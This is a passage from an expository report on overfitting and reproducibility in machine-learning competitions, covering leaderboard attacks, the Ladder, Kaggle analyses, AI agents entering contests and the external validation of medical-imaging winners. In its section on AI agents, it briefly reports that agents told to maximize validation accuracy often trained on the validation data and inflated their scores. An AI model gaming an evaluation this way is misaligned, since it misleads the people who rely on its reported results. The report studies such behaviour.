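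The public score in this example is misleading, even though nobody cheated, because the team used the same 4,000 cases to choose its changes and to measure the result.

### Climbing a leaderboard with random guesses

A team that sets out to exploit the feedback can do so without any model at all. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on a competition where every answer is 0 or 1:

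1. Submit many random lists of 0s and 1s.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each test case, take the majority answer among the kept lists, and submit the result.

With 4,000 public labels, a random list gets about 2,000 right, give or take 32. The kept lists average about 2,025, so each contains a very faint hint about the answers. Taking the majority adds the hints together. If k is the number of random lists and n the number of public labels, the final entry's public accuracy is roughly

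Φ(0.56 × √(k/n))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 4,000 public labels, that gives:

| Random lists submitted | Public accuracy | Private accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 54% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 61% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 71% | 50% |

Hiding which test cases are public doesn't stop the attack. Rounding scores to five decimal places, as Kaggle did, doesn't stop it either, because the attack tolerates errors of up to about 1/√n, or 0.016 here. Limiting submissions does help. A team allowed five a day for a month gets 150 attempts, and the resulting score of 54% would not win a contest that real models can solve. But a team could start from two good models and guess only on the cases where the models disagree.

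A separate private leaderboard protects the prizes from this attack, but the public ranking is still wrong. The protection is weaker if the final score includes cases that teams have already had feedback on. In the Volvo contest, these cases made up 20% of the total. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends judging contestants only on test examples that never contributed to a reported score.

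### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, gives teams less feedback. It displays a new score only when an entry beats the team's previous best by a set margin, η. In terms of error, where lower is better, the organisers do the following for each submission:

- Compute the entry's error on the public test cases.
- If it is lower than the displayed error by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and display that.
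- Otherwise, display the old figure again.

With a margin of 0.01, a team might see this:

| Submission | Actual public error | Displayed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.204 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.196 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.187 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.183 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.176 | 0.18 |

The team can't tell from the leaderboard that its second entry was slightly better than its first. This hides some real progress, but also the tiny random differences that the attack relies on.

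The guarantee concerns the gap between the displayed error and the true error of the team's best entry so far. After t submissions, the probability that this gap exceeds ε + η is at most

exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) × log(4t/η) + 1)

This holds however cleverly the team uses the feedback. The displayed error can fall only about 1/η times, and all other replies repeat the previous one, so relatively few sequences of feedback are possible. The team's strategy can therefore lead to only a limited number of entries, and the error measured on a large test set is unlikely to be far off for any of them.

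The guarantee is weak for a competition of ordinary size. With 4,000 test cases and 1,000 submissions, even the best margin ensures, with 95% confidence, only that the displayed error is within about 22 percentage points of the true error. Getting within 5 points would take about 350,000 test cases. The advantage is that the possible gap between the two grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions instead of the square root, which is much slower.

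The guarantee also covers one team's best score, and doesn't ensure that two teams with close scores are ranked correctly. It assumes that each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

In experiments, the Ladder did much better than its guarantee. Blum and Hardt used a version that sets its own margin, requiring each new entry to beat the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference. They attacked it with lists of random guesses at 4,000 labels. The displayed score was off by no more than the error expected from the luckiest list, which is about 2.6 points for 1,000 lists. The ordinary leaderboard would be off by about 11 points.

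They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality. In the top ten, the Ladder's only changes were to swap sixth and eighth place on the private leaderboard and reorder fifth to seventh on the public one. That contest had little overfitting, so the replay shows that the Ladder does little harm to a ranking that is already reliable, but not that the contest needed it.

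### What happened in 120 Kaggle competitions

Researchers can measure adaptive overfitting directly by comparing scores on Kaggle's public and private leaderboards. If the public and private cases are random samples of the same data, an entry that isn't overfit should score about the same on both. Teams get feedback only from the public cases, so overfitting should push public scores above private ones.

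*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) compared public and private leaderboard scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, because they could calculate how much those scores should vary by chance.

Plots of every submission's public accuracy against its private accuracy show the two rising together in all but one of the 34 competitions. Serious overfitting would have made private scores level off while public scores kept rising. One competition drew more than 35,000 submissions, and its public and private scores still matched closely.

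Another analysis covered only the top 10% of submissions by public score, which should be the most overfitted. In a contest on predicting insurance purchases, their public accuracy overstated their private accuracy by about one percentage point. In a speech recognition contest, it understated private accuracy by about as much. Some overstatement would be expected even if competitors had received no feedback, because selecting entries by public score favors those that scored well by luck, an effect known as the winner's curse.

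In their third and strictest test, Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random division of the test cases would produce gaps as large as the real ones. In most of the four largest accuracy contests, large gaps were more common than chance would predict. They were most common among the top 10% and least common among teams' first submissions, as overfitting would produce. But the calculation treats submissions as unrelated, although many teams use the same software, and with 200,000 test cases even a trivial gap is statistically significant. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that there may have been mild overfitting, with effects typically below one percentage point.

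Five accuracy competitions had larger average gaps:

- In one, on detecting surfaces with a robot, the organisers had not divided the cases at random.
- One had about 4,000 test cases, but they were brain recordings from only seven people.
- One had a public test set of 90 cases.
- Two had private test sets of 209 and 100 cases.

Roelofs and colleagues set these five competitions aside as outliers. That is reasonable for the first, where the two sets weren't comparable. The other four are harder to dismiss because they had small test sets, which are the easiest to overfit. The gaps in those four may well be mostly noise, and they shrank among the very best submissions, but these contests aren't evidence that small test sets are safe from overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum. The median biomedical imaging task between 2018 and 2023 had 102,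 so their reassuring result doesn't apply to most biomedical challenges.

They also question whether limits on reusing a test set make results more reliable. Their data can't answer this, because Kaggle already limited how often teams could submit, and teams knew that a private leaderboard would decide the prizes. Blum and Hardt offer one explanation for the lack of overfitting. If people use the leaderboard only to check whether an entry scores well above their previous best, they are in effect running the Ladder themselves.

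### A later look at Kaggle's scores

Bönisch and Losaria's study of Kaggle, which they made for a hackathon with limited time, covers more recent competitions. For each one, Bönisch and Losaria calculated

average discrepancy = 100 × average of |public − private| / (highest public − lowest public)

The average shift between public and private scores was typically 5–10% of the range of public scores. If public scores ran from 0.50 to 0.90, that would be an average shift of 0.02 to 0.04. The researchers took this as a sign that most entries work on unseen data.

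The formula is a rough measure of overfitting. It ignores the direction of the shift, so an entry that did better on the private cases than on the public ones counts the same as one that did worse. It also depends on the worst entry, because one very poor public score widens the range and makes every other shift look smaller.

Two contests were exceptions. In one, run by the trading firm Optiver, teams predicted closing prices, and the organisers computed the private scores on market data from after the deadline. Public scores became almost perfect while private scores barely improved. In the other, a brain tumour contest with about 310 samples, the scores were almost indistinguishable from those of random submissions.

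In M5, a contest on forecasting Walmart sales, many teams improved their public scores by multiplying their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05. Sales had risen from May to June in each of the five previous years, but they didn't in 2016. Some teams in the public top 100 fell a long way, while others that had avoided the multipliers rose by 1,000 to 5,000 places. The teams that used multipliers had tuned their forecasts to the leaderboard, but the private scores also came from a later month. The gap between public and private results therefore reflects both adaptive overfitting and a change in the sales pattern, and neither the Optiver nor the M5 result contradicts what Roelofs and colleagues found for random splits.

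### Why steady scores can still produce an unsteady order

A change in score too small to affect a model's usefulness can move a team down many places on a crowded leaderboard. If 1,000 teams are spread evenly over two percentage points of accuracy, a team that loses a tenth of a point relative to the others drops about 50 places, and one that loses a full point drops about 500.

Kaggle competitors call changes of rank between the public and private leaderboards a "shake-up". Roelofs and colleagues left these changes out of their analysis because noise can produce a large shake-up even when nobody has overfitted. They found that public scores were roughly accurate, but this doesn't show that the public rankings were.

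For the photo-quality contest, Blum and Hardt used paired tests on the private data to compare the first entry on the public leaderboard with each of the other nine in the top ten. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only the eighth and ninth entries differed significantly from the first. They also split the private cases in half at random 20 times. The scores of the top 50 entries tended to rise or fall together, so most of the change in scores did not affect their order, but the small individual differences that remained could still change it.

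### What a second sample from the same source cannot reveal

Organisers usually take the public and private cases from the same collection, so close agreement between the two scores shows only that an entry works on more cases of that kind. If all the scans came from one hospital, an entry could rely on features specific to that hospital's scanner and still do equally well on both leaderboards.

A leak can escape notice in the same way. If a flaw like the timestamps in the radio-telescope contest affects both sets of cases, it raises both scores and leaves no gap between them. In Kaggle's older format, competitors could also study the test inputs, but Roelofs and colleagues assume that few teams gained much this way.

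Overfitting is hard to distinguish from a change in the data, even with a new test set. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) describes how Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two heavily used image benchmarks. Models scored noticeably lower on the new images, but their ranking stayed mostly the same. If the models' improvements over the years had come from tuning to the old test sets, they should have largely disappeared on the new ones.

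### AI agents that make many attempts

AI agents can now write, run and revise competition entries by themselves, and they can make far more attempts than most people. The competition company DrivenData tried two of them on three of its past contests. Clark, in *AI Agents in Data Science Competitions*, reports results for Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT 5.2 Codex, both since superseded. Each agent had 24 hours and no expert guidance. Clark gives the rank of the version the agent chose as its final entry and the rank of the best version it produced:

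| Contest | Agent | Final rank | Best rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying wildlife in photos | Claude | 51 of 573 | 20 |
| Identifying wildlife in photos | Codex | 20 of 573 | 11 |
| Predicting vaccination | Claude | 251 of 2,277 | 251 |
| Predicting vaccination | Codex | 297 of 2,277 | 297 |
| Scoring children's speech | Claude | 33 of 37 | 19 |
| Scoring children's speech | Codex | 19 of 37 | 12 |

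In four of the six runs, the agent had already made a better version than the one it chose. Clark attributes this to overfitting, and says the agents overfit more than in DrivenData's earlier experiments. In the wildlife contest, Claude planned to check its models on five splits of the training data but used only one.

The agents chose their final entries by their own estimates from the training data, not by leaderboard scores, so this is a different problem from overfitting a public leaderboard. The gap between the two ranks also exaggerates the loss, because Clark identified the best version after seeing how each had scored. Codex produced 62 submissions in the speech contest, and the highest score among them will be partly due to luck.

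Toledo and colleagues, who built such agents in 2025, found that results similarly got worse when the agents ran for longer. Researchers at Meta tested whether this decline was due to overfitting.

Toledo and colleagues also found that choosing the final entry by test score instead of validation score would have raised the share of runs winning a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points.

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, suspected that noise was the cause, because the agents had been scoring their own work on data splits that kept changing. They ran agents on 30 past Kaggle competitions with a split fixed in advance. They hid one tenth of the labelled data to score entries during the search and another tenth to choose the final entry. With the fixed split, the average entry beat 72% of the human leaderboard after 24 hours and 76% after 72 hours. When agents scored themselves,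 the figure stayed at about 56–57%.

Choosing the final entry using the data that guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it using the untouched data. If the agents had badly overfitted the search data, using the untouched data should have worked much better. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy scoring caused the earlier decline, but they warn that overfitting could still become a problem as agents get more computing power.

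Bertran and colleagues reached a similar result on eight datasets, with agents that each made up to several hundred attempts. The agents received their validation scores as feedback, and these stayed close to their scores on data that gave them no feedback. The agents did at least as well when the only feedback was one bit indicating whether the new model beat the best so far. This is a stricter form of the Ladder, and it gave much more useful guarantees than the calculation above. With at most 50 attempts and seven improvements, the five classification tasks had margins of error between about 0.6 and 2.5 percentage points.

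In these experiments, access to the validation data caused far more overfitting than repeated scores did. When the agents had the data and were told to "maximize validation accuracy at all costs", they often trained on it. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data.

A final score can be accurate even when many of the changes that led to it were useless. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a small language model propose changes to a classifier for 200 rounds and tested them all on the same 2,000 cases. Under one common way of choosing changes, 20.7% of those accepted brought no improvement on a separate set of 50,000 cases. Yet scores on the reused cases overstated the total improvement by only about half a percentage point, against a real gain of 6.7 points. A much stricter rule accepted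 no useless changes in that experiment and ended with a gain of 7.0 points, about the same as accepting the best-scoring change each time.

Agents also helped win a live Kaggle contest in March 2026, as NVIDIA's *Winning a Kaggle Competition with Generative AI–Assisted Coding* describes. The task was to predict which telecom customers would leave. A human expert guided three language models through 850 experiments and combined 150 of the resulting models. NVIDIA, which sells the processors used for such work, doesn't give the entry's public and private scores, so readers can't tell how much it overfitted. The other experiments used past contests or fixed datasets, and none measured the gap between public and private scores in a live competition with many agents submitting at once.

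## Whether winning methods can be rebuilt and work on new data

A private leaderboard scores each finished program on one set of test cases. Someone who later wants to use the result may need to run that program on a different computer, rebuild it from the team's description, or apply it to patients at another hospital. People call all three "reproducing" the result, but a method can succeed at one and fail at the others.

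Rerunning a team's code on the original test data shows whether the surviving files still produce the leaderboard score. If they don't, they may not contain the program that won.

Rebuilding a method from its written description shows whether the description includes what made the method work. Researchers who want to use the idea on a different organ need a complete description, and so does a company that can't legally use the winning team's code. If the rebuilt version does much worse, the team may have left out something important, or it may have been lucky in training.

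Testing the finished program on data from a new source shows whether it works outside the contest, which is what a hospital with its own scanners and patients most needs to know. Public and private leaderboards can't show this when their cases come from the same source.

### Rerunning the code

The 2017 Data Science Bowl was a Kaggle contest with $1 million in prizes for predicting from a CT scan whether a patient would develop lung cancer within a year. Its rules required the winners to release their code under an open-source licence. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Reproducible Machine Learning Methods for Lung Cancer Detection Using Computed Tomography Images*, reran the ten prize-winning solutions. The code alone was not enough to rerun them, because the teams had used different platforms and customised software packages, many of which were incompatible with current releases. Yu and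 colleagues therefore made Docker images, which bundle a program with the exact versions of the software it needs.

The organisers of PANDA, a 2020 Kaggle contest on grading prostate cancer in biopsy images, planned for this problem. *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer* (Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) describes how the organisers asked 15 of the 1,010 teams for everything needed to reproduce their final entries, including the trained models and details of the Docker images. They ran the programs on two computing systems and reproduced the leaderboard results of all 15 teams. Some programs included random steps that changed the results slightly each time, so the organisers ran those five times and averaged the scores.

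That success rate is probably higher than an ordinary contest would produce, because the teams had volunteered and the organisers had chosen them partly for their descriptions of their methods.

The RSNA's 2022 contest on detecting neck fractures in CT scans had eight prize-winning models. In *Assessing the Performance of Models from the 2022 RSNA Cervical Spine Fracture Detection Competition*, Hu, Patel, Ball and colleagues (2024) set out to test all eight at a hospital, but couldn't get the second-place model to match its contest performance using the team's released code and technical posts, so they tested only the other seven. Studies of winning models at new hospitals therefore tend to cover only the models the researchers could run.

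### Rebuilding seven methods from their descriptions

Reinke, Grab and Maier-Hein (2023), in *Challenge Results Are Not Reproducible*, tried to rebuild every entry in the ROBUST-MIS 2019 challenge without the teams' code. Programs in the challenge had to outline each surgical instrument in images from inside the body. The dataset had 10,040 annotated images from 30 operations of three types.

The challenge should have been an easy case, because the organisers had required each team to submit a description detailed enough for others to reproduce its method. Reinke and colleagues worked from those documents and the summaries in the challenge paper, and used the same programming languages and libraries wherever a team had named them. When something was missing or unclear, they went through these steps:

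1. Look for the answer in the papers that the team cited.
2. If that fails, look in other literature.
3. If that fails too, survey similar public programs and take the most popular approach that works reasonably well.
4. If two readings are equally likely, train the method both ways and keep the version that does better on validation data.

They recorded each gap as minor or major. A gap was major if the missing choice probably had a large effect on performance, or if they had little or no context for guessing it. For one team, they couldn't identify the basic network architecture.

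The teams' descriptions had the most gaps in model selection and data augmentation. Model selection means deciding which of many trained versions to submit. A team may do this by comparing several versions by hand, which leaves no trace in the code. Data augmentation means altering the training images, for example by rotating them, to give the network more varied examples. Teams usually listed the types of alteration but not their strength, frequency or order. The descriptions also had gaps in how teams split their data and how they turned the network's output into a final outline, including the cut-off values they used. Almost all of the teams clearly described their optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network during training, for which there are only a few standard choices.

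#### How the rankings changed

The challenge had two rankings, both based on a version of the Dice overlap score for images with several instruments. For accuracy, it ranked teams by how many rivals they significantly beat in paired tests. For robustness, it used each team's 5th-percentile score, so that a program which failed completely on more than 5% of the images got 0. Reinke and colleagues recalculated both on the hardest of the challenge's three test stages:

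| Team | Accuracy rank, original | Accuracy rank, rebuilt | Robustness score, original | Robustness score, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1st | 2nd | 0.17 (5th) | 0.11 (2nd) |
| A2 | 2nd | 1st | 0.26 (2nd) | 0.28 (1st) |
| A3 | 3rd | 5th | 0.00 (6th) | 0.00 (4th) |
| A4 | 4th | 3rd | 0.22 (3rd) | 0.00 (4th) |
| A5 | 4th | 4th | 0.31 (1st) | 0.04 (3rd) |
| A6 | 6th | 7th | 0.00 (6th) | 0.00 (4th) |
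| A7 | 7th | 6th | 0.19 (4th) | 0.00 (4th) |

Both rankings had a new winner. Kendall's tau between the original and rebuilt versions was 0.59 for accuracy and 0.40 for robustness.

Four pairs of teams swapped order in the accuracy ranking, but A1 and A2 stayed in the top two places and A6 and A7 in the bottom two. A researcher looking for promising methods would have picked the same two from either list.

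The robustness scores changed much more. A5 fell from 0.31 to 0.04, and A4 and A7 fell to zero. Teams moved an average of 1.6 places. (The paper gives 1.3 because it lists A1 as moving one place, when A1 rose three, from fifth to second.) A wrong cut-off or a poor choice of model version can easily ruin a score that depends on the worst 5% of images, and these were among the details teams had left out.

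Only team A2's rebuilt program produced scores much like the original's. A2 had come second in both original rankings.

#### Why the bootstrap gave no warning

Across 1,000 bootstrap samples of the test images, the order of the original accuracy ranking almost never changed, with an average tau of 1.00. The rebuilt ranking was nearly as stable, with an average tau of 0.98. The two rankings had different winners, and because both were stable, a larger test set wouldn't have made them agree.

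The bootstrap keeps the trained programs fixed and changes only the test images. It can therefore show that A1's program was better than A2's on images like these, but not that following A1's description will produce a better program than following A2's. The stability checks that challenge organisers now publish are useful, but they don't test whether the winning method can be rebuilt.

Reinke and colleagues point out two limits of their study. It covers only one challenge, and others might well do worse because this one had unusually detailed descriptions. Training is also partly random, so two identical training runs can sometimes give very different results. Only one team had reduced this problem by averaging the outputs of several models. The researchers note that their own study may not be reproducible.

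They believe poor documentation was the main cause, which seems likely given how much they had to guess. But a comparison with only the original scores can't separate the effect of missing details from the effect of chance in training. That would require retraining each team's own code several times and measuring how much the ranking changed. Reinke and colleagues would like all teams to publish their source code, although they accept that this is difficult for some companies.

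### Seven winning models in an emergency department

Hu and colleagues tested the seven neck-fracture models at a trauma centre in Toronto. The contest organisers had removed scans with motion artefacts, earlier surgery or contrast dye, and nearly half of the scans in their final test set showed a fracture. The hospital test used every eligible emergency scan from 2022, with no exclusions. These included 1,308 image series without contrast dye, of which 4.2% showed a fracture, and 521 with dye, of which 14.5% showed one.

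The main measure was the AUC, the probability that a program gives a randomly chosen scan with a fracture a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect program gets 1. The average AUC fell from 0.96 in the contest to 0.89 on scans without dye and 0.88 on scans with it. On scans without dye, the programs therefore gave the wrong scan the higher score in about 11% of pairs, compared with 4% in the contest.

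| Place in the contest | Contest AUC | Hospital AUC, no dye | Fractures found, no dye (of 55) | Hospital AUC, with dye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.97 | 0.91 | 36 | 0.94 |
| 3rd | 0.97 | 0.90 | 42 | 0.92 |
| 4th | 0.95 | 0.91 | 39 | 0.92 |
| 5th | 0.95 | 0.79 | 17 | 0.76 |
| 6th | 0.95 | 0.87 | 42 | 0.87 |
| 7th | 0.96 | 0.92 | 44 | 0.91 |
| 8th | 0.95 | 0.90 | 38 | 0.87 |

The fifth-placed model did far worse than the others at the hospital, though their contest scores had been nearly equal. The seventh-placed model had the highest AUC on scans without dye, but with only 55 fractures, the differences among the better models are too small to rank them.

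On scans without dye, the models' average sensitivity (the share of fractures a model finds) fell from 87% to 67%. Specificity (the share of fracture-free scans it correctly clears) barely changed, from 94% to 93%. On scans with dye, sensitivity was 82% but specificity fell to 72%, partly because small vessels filled with dye can look like bone fragments. None of the models had trained on scans with dye.

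A doctor would also notice how often the alarms were wrong. In the contest, 93% of the scans that the programs flagged really had a fracture. At the hospital, the figure was 35% for scans without dye. Most of that fall comes from fractures being much rarer there, as this formula shows:

share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × fracture rate) / (sensitivity × fracture rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − fracture rate))

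Even if the programs had matched their contest sensitivity and specificity at the hospital, where the fracture rate was 4.2%, only about 40% of their alarms would have been correct.

Accuracy rose from 91.0% to 91.8% on scans without dye, even though the programs missed far more fractures. A program that never reported a fracture would have been 95.8% accurate.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the models performed well enough to deserve further testing. The models found ten fractures that the hospital's radiologists had missed, but their average sensitivity was well below the 88–93% that earlier studies report for radiologists. The test may also slightly overstate the models' performance, since the hospital had supplied data to the contest, though from different patients.

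Another leading model from the same contest had the opposite problem at an outside hospital. *SpineMAE*, a paper on a newer fracture detector, reports that the model's AUC fell from 0.95 in the contest to 0.85 at the hospital. Its sensitivity stayed about the same, at 86%, but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. It also identified only 58% of the individual fractured vertebrae, so it was much better at detecting that a patient had a fracture than at locating it.

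Programs developed outside competitions also lose performance at new hospitals. Hu and colleagues mention a commercial neck-fracture detector whose regulatory submission listed a sensitivity of 92%, while two outside tests found 76% and 55%. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a systematic review, compares internal and external results for 77 studies and reports an average fall of 6%, with changes ranging from a 4% improvement to a 44% reduction. The seven contest winners, whose average AUC fell by about 7–8%, look fairly typical.

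### Where performance held up

Two studies tested top models from the RSNA's 2020 contest on finding blood clots in the lungs. One of them, *External validation of the RSNA 2020 pulmonary embolism detection challenge* (2024), retrained the winning model on the contest's public data and tested it at two hospitals. The model had an AUC of 0.96 on 238 patients at the first hospital and 0.89 on 114 patients at the second, which used a newer type of scanner.

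*External validation of a top-ranked model from the RSNA pulmonary embolism detection challenge* (2026) evaluates the second-place model, which had an AUC of 0.94 on 1,038 scans. The model found all 136 clots in the central arteries but missed 100 of the 375 further out. Its AUC for recognising patients whose only clots were in the smallest branches was 0.48, no better than guessing. Models in the contest had not been trained to pick out this group, and a hospital that looked only at the overall AUC could easily miss the weakness.

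The PANDA organisers tested their 15 reproduced programs on biopsies from the United States and Sweden that the developers had never seen. They measured agreement with specialist pathologists on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, and larger disagreements lowered the score more. Average agreement fell from 0.931 on the contest's test set to 0.862 on the American biopsies and 0.868 on the Swedish ones.

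The American set is the better test of new data. One pathologist graded all of the Swedish set and the Swedish part of the training data, so the programs could have learned that person's grading habits.

On some of the American biopsies, Bulten and colleagues also compared the programs with 20 general pathologists. The two groups agreed with the specialists almost equally (0.828 for the programs and 0.820 for the pathologists). The programs missed fewer cancers, 1.9% on average compared with 7.3% for the pathologists, but a typical program correctly cleared only 75% of the healthy biopsies, compared with 95% for a typical pathologist. Adjusting the programs' cut-offs with some local data might reduce these false alarms, but the programs would probably then miss more cancers.

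### Sending 41 programs to 32 institutions

The largest of these tests was part of the 2022 Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, on outlining brain tumours in MRI scans. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers sent programs to the institutions that held the scans, so the scans never had to leave. They tested 41 models on scans from 2,625 patients at 32 institutions on six continents. These models had not trained on any data from 24 of those institutions.

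Of the 41 models, only five were new entries. The other 36 came from BraTS 2021, an earlier brain tumour challenge. Models from that challenge took the first six places, although their developers had not designed them for this test. The top model had a median Dice score above 0.9 at most institutions. For comparison, average agreement between human annotators is about 0.83.

Average scores were noticeably lower at several institutions, and even the top model failed badly on some patients. These failures occurred both at institutions that had supplied training data and at new ones. Some models mislabelled signs of another disease as swelling around the tumour, or missed small pieces of tumour separate from the main mass.

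Scores differed much more between institutions than between the leading models at any one institution. A hospital choosing among the top few models would therefore learn more by testing one on its own scans than by comparing their leaderboard ranks.

The scores may be too high. Institutions in the network made their reference outlines by correcting the output of existing models trained on BraTS data, including an nnU-Net. The corrected outlines may still resemble that output, which would favour programs similar to those models. One of the organisers also checked the reference outlines for 1,201 patients and found major errors in 125, but leaving those patients out made no significant difference to the results.

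Setting up the software for the test took several weeks of emails and video calls, and five institutions could run only some of the models, mainly because older entries didn't work with their graphics processors. Zenk and colleagues warn that changes in staff, hardware or software could make such a network hard to maintain. *The MICCAI Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) Challenge 2024* (2025) reports that the 2024 edition dealt only with methods for training across institutions, and that its "sites" were portions of a dataset on one system. The organisers plan to return in 2027 with a larger and more varied group of patients, according to *The Federated Tumor Segmentation and Classification (FeTS++) Challenge* (2026).

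Winners of other challenges have not always stayed ahead on new data. *Multi-institutional Prognostic Modeling in Head and Neck Cancer* reports tests of a challenge's models on three outside datasets. Performance fell on two of them, but the order of the models stayed fairly consistent. The top model kept first place on two datasets and lost it on the third to a simpler model that used patient records and tumour size.

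### Testing a winner on new patients

Two prospective studies have tested ADAE, the program that won a 2020 Kaggle contest on recognising melanoma in photographs of skin. In a prospective study, researchers settle on the program and the test before they collect the cases, which makes it harder to choose favourable data.

The first was by Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence*. They set a threshold in advance, aiming to catch 95% of melanomas, and tested the program on patients who had already agreed to a biopsy. The review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that on 603 skin lesions, 95 of them melanomas, sensitivity was 96.8%, close to the target, and specificity was 37.4%.

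The program raised a false alarm for about six in ten harmless lesions, but doctors had already judged all of these lesions suspicious enough to biopsy. If they had followed the program strictly, they would have avoided about 190 of the 508 unnecessary biopsies and missed three melanomas. The result may not apply to everyone, because 96% of the participants were White.

The second study, *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*, took place at eight German hospitals with four camera setups. The program found 92% of melanomas and dermatologists found 73%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was only slightly higher, at 0.798 compared with 0.781. These figures imply a specificity of about 68% for the program and 83% for the dermatologists, so much of the program's advantage in sensitivity came from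 flagging more lesions as melanoma. The researchers had extended the winning program to average its predictions over several photographs of each lesion, so the result partly reflects work done after the contest.

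## What competitors are rewarded for, and why the result is seldom used

Some winning methods work quite well on new data, so poor performance can't be the only reason few of them are used. Organisers reward a team for scoring well on one test set by a deadline. Afterwards, the team's program will only be used if someone still needs an answer to the organisers' question and can run the program and keep it up to date.

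### Who enters biomedical challenges, and how they work

The fullest evidence on how competitors work comes from surveys of the 35 challenges, with 80 tasks between them, at two biomedical imaging conferences in 2021, ISBI and MICCAI. The organisers of all 80 tasks agreed to take part. *Biomedical image analysis competitions* (Eisenmann, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) reports the participants' answers, and *Why is the winner the best?* (Eisenmann, Reinke and colleagues, 2023) adds surveys of organisers and winners.

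The participants' questionnaire had up to 168 questions, and teams filled it in before they knew their final rank. In the 20 challenges where the researchers could contact teams directly, the median response rate was 72% (range 11% to 100%). In the other 15, the organisers passed on the link, so the response rate is unknown. The researchers received 292 completed forms and analysed 249. They used the answers from ISBI, the earlier conference, only to improve the questionnaire, so the results on participants cover only MICCAI.

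Respondents could give several reasons for taking part:

| Reason | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Exchanging knowledge | 70% |
| Comparing their method with others | 65% |
| Getting access to data | 52% |
| Being part of the challenge's publication | 50% |
| Winning | 42% |
| Networking | 31% |
| Awards or prize money | 16% |

Some tasks offered no prize money, which lowers the last figure, and people may prefer to say they came to learn. But none of these reasons depends on anyone using the program after the contest. A team that has compared its method with others and co-authored the challenge paper already has much of what it wanted.

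Most respondents (86%) worked or studied at academic institutions, and about a third were doctoral students. For 54%, this was their first machine-learning competition. The median team had three members and didn't decide to submit until two and a half weeks before the deadline. It spent 80 working hours on its method, although answers ranged from one hour to 5,000. About a third of respondents said they hadn't had enough time, and most of those wanted a few more weeks.

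With so little time, competitors have good reason to adapt something that already works. Of the respondents, 94% used deep learning, and 84% of their networks were based on a common architecture such as the U-Net. Only 9% of respondents searched the literature, found nothing suitable and built something new. Most entries were therefore variations on existing methods, and even a winning variation may add little worth adopting.

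Only 22% of teams included an expert in the medical or biological problem, while 71% of the deep-learning entrants considered the challenge's metric when choosing their settings. A team without such an expert may improve its score without noticing that the improvement has no medical value. Eisenmann and colleagues suspect that competitors largely overfit to the current metrics instead of solving the underlying problem. Some organisers reported that entries had become much better at labelling pixels but hardly any better on whole cases, where performance usually matters more to doctors.

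In one task, the metric didn't match the training data. According to the supplement to *Why is the winner the best?*, teams designing skull implants trained their programs to fill in the missing part of a skull, but the organisers compared the results with real implants, which have a different shape.

### How the organisers judged the results

In 54 responses, organisers judged that 43% of the winning algorithms had beaten the state of the art. They considered 11% of the problems solved, 79% partially solved and 8% unsolved. They saw substantial progress in 47% of the tasks and minor progress in 32%.

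These are the organisers' own opinions, and after spending a year running a challenge they probably want to see progress in it. Even so, they judged that fewer than half of the winners were more accurate than the best existing method. A winner can also be useful in other ways. One was about as accurate as the best existing method but ran 19 times faster and used 60% less graphics memory.

The 11% figure is a harsh measure, because a challenge can make real progress without fully solving its problem. Organisers considered a third of the pathology problems completely solved, compared with 12% in surgery and 8% in radiology. They blamed the remaining failures mostly on difficult imaging conditions such as blur, on data from new sources, and on particular classes that the programs handled badly.

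Several organisers also complained that the entries were too alike. Scores often differed only in the fourth decimal place.

### What set the winners apart

Eisenmann and colleagues matched the participants' answers to the final rankings to find out what winners did differently. More of the winners were determined to win (64%, compared with 40% of the others). Winners had worked 120 hours before deciding to submit, compared with 56 for the others, and they spent twice the share of their development time studying cases where their program had failed.

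The researchers then tested each trait separately, using a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks. No trait was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Before the correction, eight had passed the usual 5% threshold, including the number of developers on the team, the time spent preparing data, access to a professionally managed computing cluster, and whether the team had considered the metric when choosing its settings.

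The questionnaires yielded more than 100 traits, so about five would have passed by chance even if none made a difference, and it isn't surprising that eight did. But the survey included only 22 winners, enough to detect only very large differences. Some of these traits may well help a team win, and the survey can't show which.

Eisenmann and colleagues also ran a separate survey of winners, which received 38 responses. All the winners had used data augmentation, such as rotating the training images, and 97% had preprocessed their images. But 85% of deep-learning entrants in the larger survey also used augmentation, so it does little to explain why the winners won. The winners rated three strategies most highly: analysing failures, knowing the state of the art, and designing the method with the metric in mind. Losing teams might have recommended the same strategies, but the researchers put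 these questions only to winners.

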